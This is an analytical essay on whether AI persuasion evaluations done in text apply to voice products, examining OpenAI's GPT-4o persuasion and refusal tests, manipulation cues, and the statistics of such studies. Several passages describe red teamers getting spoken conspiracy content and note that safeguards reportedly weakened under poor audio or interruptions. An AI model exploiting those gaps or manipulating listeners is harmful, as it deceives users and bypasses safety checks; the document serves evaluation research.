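# Whether text persuasion scores apply to real-time AI voice

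## What a persuasion score measures and what a voice changes

Persuasion tests for AI measure how far a conversation with a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, moves people's opinions. Developers and public institutes run them because a system that shifts opinions cheaply could serve political campaigns, scammers or propagandists. Most of these tests use text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran almost 19,000 typed conversations and note that most earlier evaluations also used text. Google DeepMind's manipulation tests, which supplied results for the published safety documents of its Gemini 3 Pro model, used typed chat too, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, leave audio to future research.

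OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. A developer can score a model's persuasiveness in typed conversations and then sell it as a voice product. Whether the score still applies depends on what the test measured and on what changes when the model speaks.

### Persuasion and manipulation

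Persuasion is changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication that they remain free to reject. Manipulation is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgment instead of giving them reasons. A surgeon who shows a patient the survival figures for an operation is persuading, but it would be manipulation to invent the figures or frighten the patient into signing before there is time to think.

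Researchers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one kind, alongside rational persuasion, and separates both from coercion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as separate things. Both accounts base the distinction on how a person's mind is changed, and in practice the methods are often mixed. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

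Most persuasion tests do not measure how a conversation changed someone's opinion. Researchers ask for the opinion before and after, and a move from 50 to 60 looks the same whether good evidence or a false promise caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. To study manipulation, they used a second language model to search each reply for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. On public policy topics, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the researchers had told the model to use them, compared with 8.8% when the model had a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people they moved, so a persuasion score is weak evidence of whether a model manipulated people. Manipulation is also harder to detect in speech, because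 anyone who checks a voice product by reading transcripts will miss a pleading or alarmed tone.

### How researchers compute the score

Suppose a city proposes a charge for driving in its centre. Researchers ask 2,000 people to rate their support for it from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. They randomly assign half to chat with an AI that argues for the charge and the other half, the control group, to chat with an AI about cooking. Everyone then answers the question again. The average is now 61 in the first group and 53 in the control group.

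The persuasion effect is the average opinion change in the treated group minus that in the control group:

(61 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 8 points

The control group's three points matter because people can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI's argument, such as having time to think about the question. People are assigned to the groups at random, so the two groups start out roughly equal and researchers can compare their final averages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and adjust for each person's opening answer to make the estimate more precise. Their experiments covered 76,977 people in the UK, and typical effects were around 10 points. Simon compares a shift of that size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

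An effect of 8 points is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by 8 or that one person in ten moved by 80. Its size also depends on what the control group did. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group had a neutral chat. In Google DeepMind's tests, the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the score measured only how much more persuasive the model was than the cards. The cards worked unusually well on health topics, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest partly explains the model's weak results there. If a text study and a voice study use different control groups, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the voice.

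A persuasion score also depends on when the effect is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Absolute effect and ratio to a human

Researchers often compare the AI with a human baseline, which is the persuasion effect of a person or of a message a person made. The AI's absolute effect is the number of points by which it moved people, and the ratio is that number divided by the human baseline. The invented figures below show how speech could change one of these scores but not the other.

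| | AI effect (points) | Human effect (points) | AI as share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Speech multiplies both effects by 1.5 | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Speech adds 4 points to both | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Speech helps only the human | 8 | 15 | 53% |

If speech makes people and AI both 50% more persuasive, the AI moves each listener 50% further but the ratio stays at 80%. A developer who tracked only the ratio would report no change. If speech helps only the human, the ratio falls steeply even though the AI is as persuasive as before. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports the result for spoken conversation as 65% of the human effect. That percentage alone cannot show whether the voice moved people more than text would have.

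The ratio also depends on which humans researchers compare the AI with. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3. The AI beat the crowd workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6, so its own effect was 12.9 points in both comparisons. That is about 2.7 times the crowd workers' effect and 1.6 times the debaters'.

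Percentages cause a related confusion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word written message from the same model, a difference of 41%. The figure in points is the one needed to judge how much a voice product will change its users' opinions. A percentage is more useful for judging whether campaigns will replace their human staff with machines, but it must then compare the machine with humans who are speaking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that humans may be more or less persuasive in audio, on video or face to face.

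### Three kinds of voice system

Voice products differ in how much of the sound reaches the model. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded voice system, a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turned the user's words into text, a language model wrote a reply, and speech synthesis read the reply aloud. The language model in such a chain receives only text, without the user's sarcastic tone or nervous pauses. It also chooses only the words of the reply, and the synthesiser determines how they sound. According to OpenAI, the results were slow and stilted. A text persuasion score is easiest to apply to this kind of system, because the model that writes the spoken replies is the same one that was tested in text. Unless the developer has asked it for shorter spoken answers, only the delivery differs from the text test.

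A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a text step between, so prosody (the pitch, loudness, pace and intonation of speech) can affect the reply and be part of it. Skipping the text step also cuts latency, the delay between the end of the user's turn and the start of the system's reply. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o responded to audio in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, close to the timing of human conversation. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, but in strict turns. It waited for silence before answering, so it could cut in when the user paused briefly to think. A text persuasion score is less reliable for a speech-to-speech model, because a model that generates speech directly may not choose the words it would have typed.

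Full-duplex systems can listen and speak at the same time, so either side can interrupt. GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model of July 2026, uses this design. It decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool, and it can say "mhmm" while the user is talking. It also hands questions that need search or longer reasoning to a separate model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and works the answer into the conversation. One spoken answer can draw on both models, so a persuasion score for GPT-5.5 in typed chat would cover only part of what a GPT-Live user hears. OpenAI also plans to replace the background model as newer ones appear.

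### What speech changes

The most obvious thing a voice adds is prosody, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the features that could make an AI system more persuasive. A warm or confident delivery might make a weak argument more convincing than it would be in print. Prosody might also make the speaker less persuasive. A cheerful voice reading out casualty figures is off-putting, and a listener who notices that the emotion is synthetic may trust the content less.

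Voice mostly changes the user's response time, because a text chatbot already answers almost at once. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's delay was under a second, but the person typing could take up to four minutes before the platform ended the conversation. Few people stay silent that long when speaking. Pressure to answer quickly leaves less time to think of an objection, which should favour the persuader. But the listener benefits from being able to interrupt easily and stop a long argument after its opening sentence.

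Speech also delivers fewer words per minute than a screen can. The AI in those experiments wrote 294 words per reply. At 150 words a minute, one such reply would take almost two minutes to speak, and six, the number of exchanges in a typical conversation there, would take nearly twelve. The typed conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so the other person would have hardly any time to speak. A voice product has to give shorter replies or talk for much longer. This should lower a spoken model's effect if persuasion depends on information density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes. But if people skim long written replies and take in only a few points anyway, the loss may be small.

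Someone who doubts a statistic in a typed chat can scroll up, compare it with an earlier claim or paste it into a search engine, while someone who hears it usually has no text to go back to. That could help a persuader whose facts are wrong. It could also make accurate evidence less persuasive, because people cannot be persuaded by evidence they did not follow or have forgotten. Some products reduce this difference somewhat. ChatGPT Voice, for example, can now show cards with weather or stock prices during a conversation.

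Finally, a voice can give a stronger sense that someone is present. People may find it harder to contradict a speaker than to dismiss a paragraph, and OpenAI suggested in 2024 that a human-like voice might lead users to trust mistaken answers too readily. Participants may also report agreement out of politeness without having changed their minds, which complicates the measurement. But a voice that sounds synthetic could reduce persuasion, because listeners who know they are talking to a machine may discount what it tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were typing to a human or an AI, and a synthetic voice could make that impossible to hide.

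Some of these influences could make voice more persuasive than text and others less, and reasoning alone cannot determine the net effect. Text scores may understate the risk of a voice product if tone, time pressure and presence add more persuasive power than the slower flow of information removes. They may overstate it if a text chatbot persuades mainly through the volume of facts it can put on a screen. The effect of speech might also vary so much with the topic, voice, listener and system design that no single correction could convert a text score into a voice score. A developer would then have to test the spoken product itself.

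## OpenAI's 2024 persuasion tests of GPT-4o in text and voice

In August 2024, OpenAI published two studies of GPT-4o's persuasiveness in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. One study used written articles and typed chat, and the other used recorded and live speech. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a borderline Medium risk for persuasion in text and a Low risk in voice. The two studies measured different opinions and used different human baselines, so comparing them cannot show whether speech made the model less persuasive.

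### The scale behind the ratings

The ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models. The version then in force, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each risk as Low (not yet a significant problem), Medium, High or Critical. It could deploy a model only if the model scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

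OpenAI reports that it pre-registered its persuasion thresholds, fixing them before it saw the results, but the system card does not give them as numbers. Both studies tested whether GPT-4o was more persuasive than people, which suggests that the threshold between Low and Medium was close to the persuasiveness of human-made content. The High threshold was much higher. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the policy's later revision, describes it as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". It also argues that society could not cope with a persuader at the Critical level, even with advance warning. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the original policy but found it vague in several places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high.

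The Medium band covered models with very different persuasive abilities, from one that could just about match human writers to one almost able to change a country's politics. Models slightly below and slightly above the border between Low and Medium might hardly differ, and OpenAI placed GPT-4o's text only "marginally" above that border.

The voice rating also had no effect on the release. A model's overall rating was its highest in any category, and GPT-4o scored Low in everything except persuasion. Its Medium rating for text persuasion therefore made its overall rating Medium, which OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy. A Medium for voice would have left the overall rating unchanged, and only a High would have prevented the model's release until safeguards lowered the score.

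### The text study

For the text study, OpenAI had GPT-4o write political articles and argue its case as a chatbot, then compared the effects on people's opinions with those of articles by professional human writers. The topics were abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and OpenAI split the results into liberal and conservative. In aggregate, the AI was no more persuasive than the human articles, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. There was probably one comparison for each combination of topic, political direction and AI format.

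OpenAI does not specify what it counted as a win, so it is unclear how much the three wins mean. If it counted any lead, however small, an AI exactly as persuasive as the professionals would win about six of twelve comparisons, so three wins would suggest that GPT-4o was slightly less persuasive than they were. If it counted only statistically significant leads, at the usual 5% error rate, an equally persuasive AI would average fewer than one false win in twelve comparisons, so three would be good evidence that GPT-4o beat the professionals on some topics. The Medium rating appears to be based on these wins, because the aggregate result gives no reason for it.

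The chatbot could also answer a reader's objections, an advantage over the human-written articles that had little to do with the quality of its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that GPT-4o's conversations persuaded people more than its written messages. If some of the three wins belonged to the chatbot, those wins may show that a conversation persuades better than an article, whoever provides it. A comparison with humans in typed chat would have separated the effect of conversation from the effect of the AI's arguments, but OpenAI reports none. It also gives no sample size for the text study.

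### The voice study

For voice, OpenAI switched from asking about abortion or the minimum wage to measuring changes in "hypothetical party preferences", and it surveyed people again a week later. More than 3,800 people took part, all living in US states where three election forecasters (the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball) each rated the Senate race Likely, Solid or Safe for one side. OpenAI presumably chose these states to avoid influencing a close election.

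Participants heard an audio clip or had a spoken conversation of several turns. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a human in each format.

| | Straight after | One week later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% | 14% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% | 20% |
| AI clip | 6.08% | −0.72% | none |
| Human clip | 7.82% | 1.19% | 15% |

The last column divides the effect after a week by the effect straight after. OpenAI itself reports that the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones and that the AI clips had 78%. The table agrees with both ratios:

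5.74 ÷ 8.85 = 0.65

6.08 ÷ 7.82 = 0.78

No other pairing of the four immediate figures produces both ratios. OpenAI also describes the AI's one-week results in prose. The two human one-week results appear only in its chart, and the table is based on the assumption that the chart lists the four conditions in the same order for the immediate and one-week results.

OpenAI does not explain what its percentages measure. A result of 5.74% could mean that people moved an average of 5.74 points on a 100-point scale of party preference, or that the share of people preferring a party rose by 5.74 percentage points. The ratio to the human effect is the same under both interpretations, but the size of the effect on an individual differs.

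### Conversation helped the humans but not the AI

GPT-4o's persuasive effect was 78% of the human speakers' effect in clips but 65% in conversation, the format closest to a voice product. The humans' effect was 1.03 points larger in conversation than in a clip, while GPT-4o's was 0.34 points smaller. Had GPT-4o's effect stayed at 6.08% in conversation, it would have been 69% of the human effect. So about nine of the thirteen percentage points between 78% and 65% come from the humans doing better, and about four from the AI doing worse.

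One possible reason is that GPT-4o stopped too easily when listeners interrupted. OpenAI describes its models as deferential because they let users "take the mic" at any time. A model that stops whenever the listener speaks may never finish its argument, whereas a clip plays in full. Human speakers may also have been better at noticing which point mattered to the listener. OpenAI did not test either explanation, and the difference may be due to chance.

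### How much of the effect lasted

Most of the effect was gone within a week. The AI conversation kept about a seventh of its immediate effect and the human conversation about a fifth. The AI conversation's effect was 65% as large as the human conversation's at first, but only 46% as large after a week (0.82 ÷ 1.78). The negative result for the AI clip means its listeners ended up slightly further from the position it argued for than they would have been without it.

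In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, typed conversations kept a similar share of their initial effect, about 15%, but after five to ten months instead of one week. Those experiments used other models and measured views on other questions, and party preference may return to its starting point quickly because many people have held it for years. The comparison therefore does not show that spoken persuasion fades faster.

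After participants completed the follow-up survey, OpenAI gave them a thorough debrief that included audio clips arguing the opposite case. The debrief therefore did not cause the decline, but any later survey of the same people would have measured its effect along with that of the original clip or conversation.

### How precise the figures are

The text of OpenAI's report gives no confidence intervals, the ranges that show how far an estimate might be off by chance. It does not say how many people were in each condition or how many answered the second survey. A rough calculation can still show what a study of this size could detect. Assume five equal groups of 760 people, one for each condition and one control group, and assume that individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that people's responses vary widely around the average. The margin of error for the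 difference between two groups would then be:

1.96 × 25 × √(2 ÷ 760) ≈ 2.5 points

On these assumptions, the human lead of 3.11 points in conversation would be larger than chance alone would usually produce, though the true lead could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.6 points. The human lead of 1.74 points for clips could be due to chance, and GPT-4o might have equalled the human clips or slightly beaten them. The evidence that conversation helped humans more than it helped the AI would be weaker still. The difference is only 1.37 points, and the margin of error would be about 3.6 points because the comparison involves four groups instead of two.

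All four results after a week would also fall within 2.5 points of zero. A study of this size could show that most of the effect had disappeared, but it could hardly distinguish a remaining effect of 14% from one of 20%, or from none. The true margins may be wider or narrower, depending on how OpenAI measured party preference and whether it adjusted for people's earlier answers.

### Why the two ratings do not compare text with voice

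OpenAI's two studies of GPT-4o differed in much more than whether people read or heard the arguments, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of speech. To isolate it, a test would have some people read GPT-4o's arguments for a position and others hear the same arguments, then ask everyone the same question.

| | Text study | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| AI formats | Articles and typed chat | Audio clips and spoken conversation |
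| Human baseline | Articles by professionals | Human audio clips and conversations |
| Opinion measured | Abortion, minimum wage, immigration | Hypothetical party preference |
| Survey a week later | Not reported | Yes |
| Rating | Borderline Medium | Low |

The change of outcome matters because some opinions are easier to move than others. Someone who has voted for the same party for twenty years may have no settled view of the right minimum wage. Whether in writing or aloud, a persuader could easily change that person's mind about wages without affecting their party preference. Comparing GPT-4o's 5.74% in spoken conversation with the effects of around 10 points that typed chats had on political issues in the UK therefore can't isolate the effect of voice, because the gap might also come from the question or the country.

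The human baseline also differed between text and voice. In text, GPT-4o was compared with professional writers, but its chatbot was not compared with humans in conversation. In voice, it was compared with human speakers whom OpenAI does not describe. They may have been trained campaigners or ordinary members of the public. The choice of human baseline can change a ratio a great deal, as the gap between crowd workers and elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed. Whether GPT-4o's 65% is a strong or weak result therefore depends on how good the speakers were.

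GPT-4o also had more chances to reach Medium in the text study, which reported twelve separate comparisons with humans, than in the voice study, which reported two. If an AI is no better than the humans but has a 5% chance of seeming better in any one comparison, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 46% over twelve comparisons and about 10% over two. OpenAI might have found a few wins in the voice study too if it had also split those results by topic and political direction.

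OpenAI's main finding was almost the same in its text and voice studies, that GPT-4o was not more persuasive than humans. The ratings differ because of three of the twelve text comparisons, which had no equivalent in the voice study.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that GPT-4o's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". It tested only one of the four Preparedness categories, persuasion, in audio, and tested the other three on the model's text capabilities. The persuasion study supports only the narrower conclusion that the voice did not beat the human speakers at changing party preference. It does not show whether GPT-4o would have been less persuasive if the same people had read its words.

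### The case for OpenAI's reading

OpenAI still had good evidence for its Low rating for voice. It set its thresholds in advance, so it could not move them after an unwelcome result. It tested both recordings and live conversations, and it matched formats better than in the text study by comparing AI clips with human clips and AI conversations with human conversations. This is roughly the comparison needed to judge whether GPT-4o could persuade people better than a human canvasser on the telephone. The follow-up also reduced the risk of mistaking a brief reaction for a lasting change of mind.

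GPT-4o was less persuasive than the humans with both the clip and the conversation, immediately afterwards and a week later. Even if the exact ratios are uncertain, nothing in the figures suggests that its voice was extraordinarily persuasive. If High required the ability to change a country's politics, GPT-4o was far below that level in this test.

But comparing one AI conversation with one human conversation leaves out how many conversations an AI and a human can each hold. Based on the study's immediate effects, a campaign would need about 1.5 AI conversations to match the total change from one human conversation (8.85 ÷ 5.74). Based on the effects a week later, it would need about 2.2 (1.78 ÷ 0.82). A campaign that could run thousands of AI conversations at once, each for less than half the price of a human one, would get more change for its money from AI, even though each AI conversation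 persuades less. A threshold based on human performance does not account for this risk, in text or in voice.

The study also provides little evidence about long-term use. Each participant heard a clip or had a conversation, and OpenAI does not report how long these lasted. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day may come to trust it in a way that a single session cannot reproduce, and OpenAI itself raised the possibility of attachment over longer periods. OpenAI also does not report whether participants knew they were talking to an AI, or what instructions GPT-4o received. It says it tried various methods to bring out a model's full abilities in its Preparedness tests, but not which ones it used for persuasion. A model given a vague instruction to argue for a party might do much worse than one a campaign had carefully prepared.

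### Emphatic and emotional speech

Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI already knew that its text models could do this. Some testers worried that the same falsehoods might be more persuasive or harmful in audio, especially if someone told the model to speak emotively or emphatically.

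OpenAI responded by citing its persuasion ratings of Medium for text and Low for voice. These ratings do not answer the red teamers' question, which was whether an emotional delivery makes a claim more convincing than a plain one. The voice study compared GPT-4o with humans, and OpenAI does not report telling the model to sound angry, frightened or urgent, or comparing styles of delivery. The study also measured party preference, so it gives no direct evidence on whether people believed a conspiracy theory.

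A fairly simple test would isolate the effect of prosody by having GPT-4o read the same false claim to half the participants in a flat voice and to the other half in an alarmed voice. If the alarmed voice proved more convincing, the Low rating for the ordinary voice would not apply to the whole product, because a user or a campaign could ask for the alarmed one. Listeners might instead find the alarm unconvincing and believe the claim less.

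OpenAI was more cautious about erotic and violent speech, which it restricted because such content "may be more evocative or harmful" aloud than in writing. It reported no experiment on listeners to support this decision. For political and false claims, it relied on a persuasion study that did not vary the delivery.

### Refusals that carried over from text to audio

GPT-4o's system card also reports a test in which text results did carry over to speech. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests in text, such as requests for instructions on an illegal activity, and checked whether it would also refuse them in speech.

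OpenAI took the written requests from its existing safety tests and converted them to audio with its speech synthesis system, Voice Engine. GPT-4o listened to each request and answered in speech. OpenAI then transcribed the answers and ran its standard rule-based text classifier on the transcripts. The share of safe answers was 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio. The share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse was 0.89 in text and 0.91 in audio. Results were similarly close in the most serious categories. For extremist propaganda, the category nearest to persuasion, the share of safe answers was 1.0 in both text and audio.

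The PDF edition of the card has two conflicting sets of these figures. In the main text, OpenAI reports that the share of safe answers was 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio, while the appendix gives 0.99 and 1.0, as the web page does. Unsafe answers fell from 1% in text to roughly none in audio according to the appendix, but rose by two-fifths, from 5% to 7%, according to the main text. Refusals mostly carried over to speech on either set of figures, but only the appendix figures support the claim that nothing was lost.

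OpenAI also acknowledges that synthetic requests may not reflect the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of ordinary use. It saw anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards became less reliable when the audio was poor or when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. Interruptions are common in live conversation, so a test that feeds in one clear recording at a time may overstate how reliably the model refuses.

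Refusals that carry over from text to voice do limit some persuasion, because a model that refuses to produce extremist propaganda can't persuade anyone with it in either form. But most persuasion uses content that a model has no reason to refuse, such as an argument for a higher minimum wage. The danger of that content depends on how people respond to it, which can't be measured from a transcript.

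If GPT-4o says "You need to decide tonight" once in a relaxed voice and once in a nearly panicked one, the classifier must give both the same score because the transcripts are identical. A listener might ignore the first and act on the second. OpenAI recognises that transcripts can miss properties of speech. Its examples are background noises, sound effects and the wrong voice, which it checks for with separate classifiers. It describes no such check for pressure or pleading in the model's tone.

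A test of whether text persuasion scores apply to voice needs to present the same content in text and audio and measure how real people react to it. The refusal test used the same requests in text and audio, but it scored only the model's words. The voice persuasion study did measure real listeners' reactions, but no group read the same arguments.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's medical knowledge only in text, and it wrote that further work was needed to see whether those results would transfer to voice, as its refusal results had. Medical answers should be an easier case than persuasion, because an examiner can mark their words right or wrong without knowing how a patient reacts to the voice.

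## Experiments that compare speech with text directly

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists ran the comparison missing from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. They gave some people a written message and others a recording of it, then measured how far each group's opinions moved. The speakers were human and listeners could not reply, but both groups received the same arguments, so any difference in persuasion beyond chance had to come from the form of the message.

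### Recorded human messages

In 1976, the social psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly gave university students a persuasive message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. Some students received an easy version and others a difficult one, which made the same case in more complicated language. The difficult version persuaded people more in writing than on either kind of tape. The easy version was most persuasive on video, less so on audio and least in writing.

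Comprehension probably explains the result with the difficult message. Students understood it better when they read it, because readers can slow down or reread a hard sentence, which they can't do while a tape is playing. They understood the easy message equally well in all three forms, so the recordings' advantage with that message must have come from something else, such as the sense of a person speaking.

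A chatbot's typed replies are often long and full of figures, so they may be closer to the difficult message than to the easy one. A voice product that reads such replies aloud unchanged could persuade people less than the text version does, while one that makes a single simple point at a time could persuade them more. Whether voice is more or less persuasive than text may therefore depend on how the developer has told the model to talk.

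Chaiken and Eagly returned to the subject in 1983 with likable and unlikable speakers. Likability made a large difference on tape but little in writing. Compared with print, tape made the likable speaker more persuasive and the unlikable speaker less persuasive. They proposed that a voice or face draws attention to the speaker, so listeners judge the message partly by who delivers it.

If people respond to synthetic voices in the same way, the effect of adding speech depends on the voice. An experiment that used one pleasant voice and one grating voice could find no effect on average even though each voice had one. Developers presumably choose voices that people like, so the likable speaker is the more relevant case for commercial products.

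Both experiments are old and used students. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues published a much larger test in 2021, using 72 political video clips and 7,609 Americans. For each of several messages, the researchers randomly assigned each person to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or receive neither, which produced 26,584 observations. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they had watched it than if they had read about it. Video's advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller. The gap between video and transcript was about as large as the gap between transcript and no message, or smaller.

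Wittenberg and colleagues called video's advantage over the transcript minimal, which is true in absolute terms. The advantage could still be large relative to the transcript's own effect. If the two were equal, for example, the video would be twice as persuasive as the transcript. The result therefore rules out a dramatic extra effect from political video, but it doesn't show that a text score would be nearly right in percentage terms. The videos also combined pictures and sound, so the result can't show how much the sound alone contributed.

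### Voice assistants and text assistants

Much of the research comparing voice and text software comes from marketing and usually measures people's attitude to a brand. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) compares voice and text virtual assistants and proposes two reasons their effects might differ. One is that a voice makes the assistant seem more human, which could give its recommendation more weight. The other is cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. Listening may take more effort than reading, which would leave less attention for noticing a sales pitch but could also make the pitch harder to take in.

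In experiments that compare them directly, voice and text assistants have tended to affect attitudes and behaviour similarly, but people remembered the brand better after text. This fits the 1976 finding that text helps when people have something to remember.

The quality of the voice may explain why other experiments disagree. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2025) compared a text agent with two synthetic voices. One voice had standard prosody, and the other had prosody aligned with the information structure of the sentence, so it stressed the words carrying new or important information, as a human speaker would. When recommending a particular coffee, for example, it would stress the brand name and not the word "coffee". The aligned voice produced a better attitude to the brand than text did, apparently because the agent seemed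 more human and its advice more personal.

This is the clearest evidence that a speaking agent can persuade people better than a typing one, and it suggests that results from older, flatter voices may not apply to current products. But brand attitudes are very different from political views. Most people have no firm opinion of a brand they have just heard of, so a pleasant delivery can sway them more easily.

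Experiments with large language models are even rarer. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents as sparse and cites only the experiment by Voorveld and colleagues. Its own experiment found that spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions, but it had no text group. A later version of *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey that Noels, Rogiers and colleagues first published in 2024, covers experiments published up to October 2025. It identifies five influences on how persuasive a model is: interactivity, model scale, prompt design, personalisation and whether people know that an AI wrote the message. Speech is not among them. That could partly reflect the search, which used no terms for voice and screened only the 250 results ranked most relevant, but the survey would probably still have included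 the question if it had been well studied.

### GPT-5 in text and in audio

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested GPT-5 in both speech and text to learn how beliefs change during a conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the model's messages, and once more at the end. GPT-5 argued for the claim if a participant's first rating was 50 or below and against it if the rating was higher.

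In the main text group, 32 people typed to GPT-5, and in the audio group 24 people could speak to it and hear its replies. Each conversation lasted four turns. Nine people in a control group discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The text and audio groups both moved significantly further towards GPT-5's side than the control group (p < 0.001 for text and p = 0.002 for audio).

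GPT-5 can persuade people in audio, but the experiment doesn't show whether it persuades them as well as in text. Moore and colleagues don't report a test comparing the two groups. The two p-values can't replace that test, because a p-value also depends on the group's size and how much its answers vary.

The published statistics allow a rough comparison. Both tests used the same nine control participants, and the t-values and degrees of freedom limit the possible ratio between the two effects. This puts the audio effect somewhere between 47% and 90% of the text effect. Text was ahead on average, but the gap would be barely statistically significant at 47% and far from significant at 90%.

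Even a clear gap would be hard to attribute to speech, because Moore and colleagues describe no random assignment between text and audio. They filled quotas for each condition and recruited some groups at different times, so they advise caution in comparing groups. They also paid audio participants $3.75 and text participants $2.50. People willing to talk aloud to a computer may be easier or harder to persuade than people who would rather type.

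The audio condition also differed from a voice product. GPT-5 was only the text model in a cascaded system. Participants saw a transcript on screen, so they could reread an argument as they could in a text chat. Moore and colleagues capped each recording at 30 seconds, or about 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and the repeated ratings would have interrupted the flow of conversation. The experiment was closer to a text chat with sound added than to a phone call, which probably made the two conditions more alike than they would be in ordinary use.

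### How many people a comparison needs

An experiment can fail to find a difference between voice and text because there is none or because it had too few people. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

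n = 15.7 × SD² ÷ gap²

The gap is the true difference between the voice effect and the text effect. SD is the standard deviation of individual results. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power.

Assume a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. To detect a gap of 2 points, an experiment would need:

15.7 × 20² ÷ 2² = 1,570 people per group

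Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed, because the gap is squared. The standard deviation is also squared, so doubling it quadruples the number too, as the table shows.

| True gap (points) | SD of 15 | SD of 20 | SD of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 883 | 1,570 | 2,453 |
| 3 | 393 | 698 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 141 | 251 | 393 |
| 10 | 35 | 63 | 98 |

The figure of 20 is an assumption, but data from Frantzi and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable. Before their conversations, participants' opinions of feminism had a standard deviation of 2.68 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 26.8 on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for each person's opening answer removes some of that variation. If opening and closing answers had a correlation of 0.67, the standard deviation left over would be:

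26.8 × √(1 − 0.67²) ≈ 20 points

A stronger correlation would make it smaller. The rough calculation for OpenAI's voice study used 25 points because OpenAI does not say whether it made such an adjustment.

The same reasoning shows how little groups of 24 and 32 can reveal. With a standard deviation of 20, the smallest gap they could detect with 80% power is:

2.8 × 20 × √(1 ÷ 24 + 1 ÷ 32) ≈ 15 points

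Typed conversations with AI moved political opinions in the UK by around 10 points. If GPT-5 had that effect in text, an experiment of this size could reliably detect a difference between speech and text only if speech raised the effect to at least 25 points.

A realistic gap is probably far smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a written message, and there is no obvious reason to expect a larger effect from switching a typed conversation to speech. Detecting a gap of 2.94 points would take about 730 people per group. Experiments on decisions instead of opinions have the same problem. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues tested whether people grant a permission when a system asks by text or by voice, with 343 participants in one experiment and 594 in another. If all 594 had been split evenly between text and voice and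 about half had said yes, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least 11 or 12 percentage points.

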